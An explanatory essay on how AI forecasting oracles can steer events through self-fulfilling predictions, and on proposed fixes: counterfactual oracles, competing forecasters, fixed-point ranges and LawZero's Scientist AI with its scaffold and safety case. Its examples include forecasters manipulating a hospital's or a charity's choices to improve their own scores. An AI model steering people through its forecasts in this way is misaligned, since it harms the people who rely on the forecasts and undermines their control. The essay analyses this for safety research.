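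Asking again only makes the published forecast more accurate for these companies, but at the bank it can bring the danger back. If users ask again after every hidden answer, a forecast of 99% comes true in the rounds used for scoring and scores better than a forecast of 5%. If they ask again after fewer than about 48% of hidden answers, the calm rounds in which they don't ask again keep the average chance of failure below 50%. A forecast that low doesn't start a run, so the 5% forecast is the only accurate one. Users could therefore sometimes ask again safely, although nobody would know the threshold for a real bank.

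Two companies can cause the same problem without either breaking the rules. In an example from Hudson and Treutlein, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer but people did read the answer from DeepMind's oracle. DeepMind's oracle does the reverse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip would cost $70 if nobody published a forecast, and otherwise costs $40 plus 60% of the published forecast. If one oracle is going to publish $70, the other should forecast $82. If the other is going to publish $82, the first should forecast $89.20. The two agree only at $100, the self-consistent forecast that the design was supposed to stop them from looking for. If several prices were self-consistent, the design would not determine which one they reached.

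The companies could agree to hide their answers on the same randomly chosen occasions. If each instead hid one answer in ten independently, both would be hidden only about one time in a hundred. An agreement between two companies seems feasible, but chip buyers also read forecasts from banks and analysts. Hudson and Treutlein point out that ordinary trading programs and even unaided people already make self-fulfilling forecasts, so it is hard to say whose answers would have to be hidden.

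Another proposed design has the oracle forecast a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world would have a reason to build another oracle and ask it the same question, which leads back to the original problem. The oracle could instead forecast a world in which nobody can build oracles, but that world might be too different from ours for the forecast to be useful, and developers can't train an oracle on events in such a world.

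A more practical suggestion is for the oracle to forecast what would happen if a much simpler program answered in its place. If this stand-in always forecast a profit of 8, the oracle would answer 9 for the company with an unread profit of 6. That is closer than 6 to the self-consistent 10.5, and the oracle wouldn't have to search for a self-consistent forecast. But the choice of stand-in affects the answer, so the oracle must have no influence over that choice.

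### What if everyone ignored the forecast?

An easier method is to ask the oracle what would happen if everyone ignored its answer. This needs no hidden rounds, and people could try it on any system that can interpret the question.

Heitzig objects that the premise becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer. People ask because they intend to use the answer, so an answer that assumes they won't use it describes the wrong situation. The same drawback appeared in the example of the 26 companies, and it is acceptable for the engineer with the bridge.

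Making sure that the oracle answers well is harder. In a counterfactual oracle's hidden rounds, people actually don't read the forecast, and the outcome shows whether it was right. If people read every answer, the imagined world never occurs, so nobody can score the forecast. Hudson and Treutlein worry that training might then favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over realistic ones.

The wording of the question can also mislead the oracle. If depositors normally read every forecast about their bank, a month in which they all ignore one is probably unusual, perhaps because of a war or a power cut. An oracle that treated the premise that nobody reads its forecast as evidence would forecast for that kind of month. Hiding answers by random draw avoids this, because the draw doesn't depend on what is happening at the bank.

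If someone learns that a bank will probably fail if nobody acts, they will want to know what they could do about it. The oracle would then have to forecast the results of several possible actions, and it could steer events by making the wrong one look best.

### Making forecasters compete

In the earlier example, an oracle gained by understating the chances of a charity's better appeal, so that the charity ran the more predictable one instead. Hudson removes this gain by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A more predictable result helps all of them equally, so the benefit cancels out.

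As before, appeal A has a 50% chance of success and appeal B has a 25% chance. For each appeal, the charity believes whichever forecaster is more optimistic, and it runs the appeal with the higher forecast.

- If both forecasters are honest, the charity runs A and both score zero.
- If one says 20% for A and the other says 50%, the charity still runs A. The false forecast has an expected squared error of 0.34, against 0.25 for the honest one, so the dishonest forecaster loses 0.09 and its rival gains as much.
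- If both say 20% for A, the charity runs B and both score zero. But either of them could have gained 0.09 by telling the truth about A.
- If one says 80% for B, the charity runs B, and an honest rival gains about 0.30.

Hudson proves that when the forecasters all know the true probabilities, the user picks the option they would prefer if they also knew those probabilities. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every set of forecasts where no forecaster could do better by changing only its own. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that don't favour particular outcomes, only this kind of competition achieves this result. Honest advice about several options is therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

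Hudson's main example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single forecaster does best by predicting exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger extra care, so 90% of these patients die. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't help, because the forecaster can predict 90% without it and 95% with it. The hospital then sees no reason to provide the care, so the second figure is never tested. A rival forecaster could gain by predicting 20% with extra care, and the hospital would then provide the care and discover which forecaster was right.

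Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, where each network could learn how its forecasts affected a simulated user's choice. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the user chose but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the user's results stopped improving early. Networks that competed against a copy of themselves avoided these problems. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and worked fastest when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

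The theorem assumes that the forecasters have the same information, and steering can return when one knows more than the other. Suppose both know that appeal A has a 30% chance of success, but only one knows that B has a 25% chance, while its rival thinks 10%. The better-informed forecaster can predict 31% for B. The charity then runs B, the worse appeal, and the forecaster still wins because 31% is closer than 10% to the true 25%.

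Another difficulty is that copies of the same model always score zero if they always give the same answer, whether or not it is true. A forecaster has a reason to be honest only if it treats its rival's answer as fixed. Hudson's training treated it as fixed, but a capable model might predict that its copy will give the same answer.

This design suits a hospital, a charity or a government that chooses from a list of options. The options have to be specific. In Hudson's example, if someone asks about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order, the forecaster can influence their choice of dish. A list of 1,000 detailed options is manageable, because repeatedly comparing two halves of the list and keeping the better half takes about ten rounds. But the design does little for a forecast that the whole public reads, because nobody chooses on behalf of all the voters in an election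 or all the shareholders who might sell.

### A range that leaves nothing to choose

For public forecasts, designers could limit the oracle's possible answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a short list of answers that people consider safe. If the company owner's AI could answer only in steps of £10,000 up to £1,000,000, it couldn't spell out SUPERINT. It could still forecast a profit of zero. At Merton's bank, even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could start a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for this design are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

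Heitzig leaves the oracle's influence alone and removes its choice. The oracle reports a range, and a rule laid down in advance determines which one. In the earlier example of filling stations, the chance that they run dry is 30% if the oracle publishes nothing, and 20% plus half the published figure if it does. Heitzig's rule builds the range as follows:

1. It starts with 30%, the chance if the oracle declines to answer.
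2. A reader might take the answer to be 30%, which would make the chance 35%, so the range has to include 35%.
3. A reader might then settle on 35%, which would make the chance 37.5%, so the range has to include that too.
4. The additions get smaller and approach 40%, where the range stops growing.

The oracle reports a range of 30% to 40%. If readers settle on any figure in that range, the resulting chance is also in the range. Heitzig calls such a range a fixed point because calculating the chance that results from each figure, then filling the gaps between those results, gives the same range again. If several ranges have this property, the oracle reports the smallest, called the least fixed point. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a least fixed point exists, even if readers' reactions change abruptly at a cut-off.

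At Merton's bank, two ranges have the property. One contains only 5%, because the chance of failure is 5% both when the oracle declines to answer and when it publishes 5%. The other runs from 5% to 95%. The rule selects the first, so the oracle publishes 5% without comparing the two on accuracy. It would still publish 5% if panic made failure 99% likely.

The smallest answer can leave out good possibilities as well as bad ones. For the founder's startup, where repeated corrections lower the forecast from 40% towards 10%, Heitzig's smallest answer is every figure from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered figures up to 40%. The founder would never learn from it that a forecast of 90% could also have come true. Heitzig's alternative rule includes every self-consistent forecast, which gives a range of 10% to 90% for the startup. That range represents the good outcomes more fairly but gives the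 founder's investors almost no information.

To apply either rule, the oracle needs to predict how people would react to ranges it has never published. Heitzig suggests that a neural network should estimate these reactions, while a separate program uses the estimates to find the range. Most of the estimates are never tested, because only the published range can be compared with a real outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to make them reliable. Training must also not reward the network for moving the search towards a particular range, or it could learn to steer events through its estimates.

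### A predictor with no stake in the result

Heitzig's rule could fit into the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict Brazil's results. The player could predict a certain defeat and then lose on purpose. If the match would otherwise be even, doing this brings the squared error close to zero, compared with 0.25 for an honest forecast of 50%.

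If people judged the footballer only on predictions about past World Cups, losing on purpose wouldn't help. LawZero similarly wants to train its predictor on a fixed collection of data, so that nothing in the training rewards or penalises it for the effects of its published answers. LawZero calls this requirement consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues extend it to choosing between saved versions of the predictor, saying that the choice must not depend on how accurate each version proved after release. That would rule out the kind of selection that brought steering back in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

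The predictor can still answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 5%, and how likely if it publishes 95%. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat each publication as an outside intervention, so that it infers nothing from the published figure about the bank's condition beforehand. A separate program, called the scaffold, looks for forecasts that would still be correct after publication. If it finds several, it chooses by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm.

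At Merton's bank, that rule selects 5%. The system as a whole then openly steers events, because its designers have decided that a surviving bank is better than a failed one. Heitzig's rule would avoid that decision, but it doesn't fit the scaffold, which publishes a single figure, whereas Heitzig's oracle reports a range.

The scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It uses the predictor to estimate how much publishing the forecast would raise the chance of harms the designers have listed, compared with publishing nothing, and blocks the forecast if the increase is too large. Publishing a forecast of 95% for the bank would raise the chance of failure from 5% to 95%, so almost any limit would block it if bank failures were on the list.

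But silence can also do harm. If depositors know that the system withholds dangerous forecasts, its refusal to discuss a troubled bank could start a run. Bengio and colleagues assume that saying nothing is the cautious option, and accept that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

They also give a mathematical test for whether a predictor favours some futures over others. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time. Any published chance of a step to the right comes true if it is between 25% and 75%, so the predictor has many self-consistent forecasts to choose from. To steer the number to 10, a predictor could publish 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. This predictor would fail the test, because swapping left and right would turn its target into −10, and a neutral predictor has to treat 10 and −10 alike. But a predictor that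 always pushed the number back towards zero would pass, since zero stays the same when left and right are swapped. A bank's failure and survival aren't mirror images, so the test may be of little use in the bank example.

### What the safety case proves

In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced the paper by Bengio and colleagues as a formal safety case. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of a listed harm by more than a set amount even when the scaffold can withhold its answers. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, times the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training multiplied it by at most 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

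The proof is a few lines of algebra if both numbers are small, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking they are. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors, which few predictors would make by chance, and that training gives no signal favouring those predictors. They illustrate this with a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They don't claim real errors are independent, and nobody can directly calculate either of the proof's two numbers in practice.

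This argument doesn't fit the oracle stories very well, because a single published number can start a bank run, and if that number is self-consistent, it isn't an error. For these stories, the protection comes mainly from the training rule and the scaffold. The theorem matters more for a predictor that would have to mislead the scaffold repeatedly.

The safety case also assumes that the data and the predictor's starting assumptions are neutral, and that an ideal predictor trained on them would recognise the relevant dangers. It leaves out misuse of honest forecasts and harm from honest mistakes. It covers only one predictor at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if two companies each ran a Scientist AI and asked it about chip prices.

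One critic doubts that a system which never acts can learn what causes what. Data alone often can't show whether a forecast caused a bank run or merely preceded one. Others replied that causes come before their effects, and that people's descriptions of causes are usually right. Bengio and colleagues also suggest setting up small, artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, then adding the results to the data. The predictor could learn from these cases that forecasts influence events, but probably not how much a forecast would influence a real bank.

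The same critic points out that honest answers can still be dangerous to follow. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI that takes actions itself. The owner in Armstrong's story faced a similar problem, building a superintelligence after reading a profit forecast. The scaffold would have to detect the danger and withhold the plan, but it might then also withhold some of the most useful answers.

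In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in April, Bengio presented the Scientist AI as an alternative to how companies now develop their most advanced systems. Critics expect its guarantees to be weaker in practice and doubt that it can catch up with those companies in time to matter. The design gives up a large head start because Bengio and colleagues don't want the predictor to begin as an ordinary language model. Such models learn by imitating people, who have aims of their own. They do suggest retraining an existing language model with their methods as an experiment, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.
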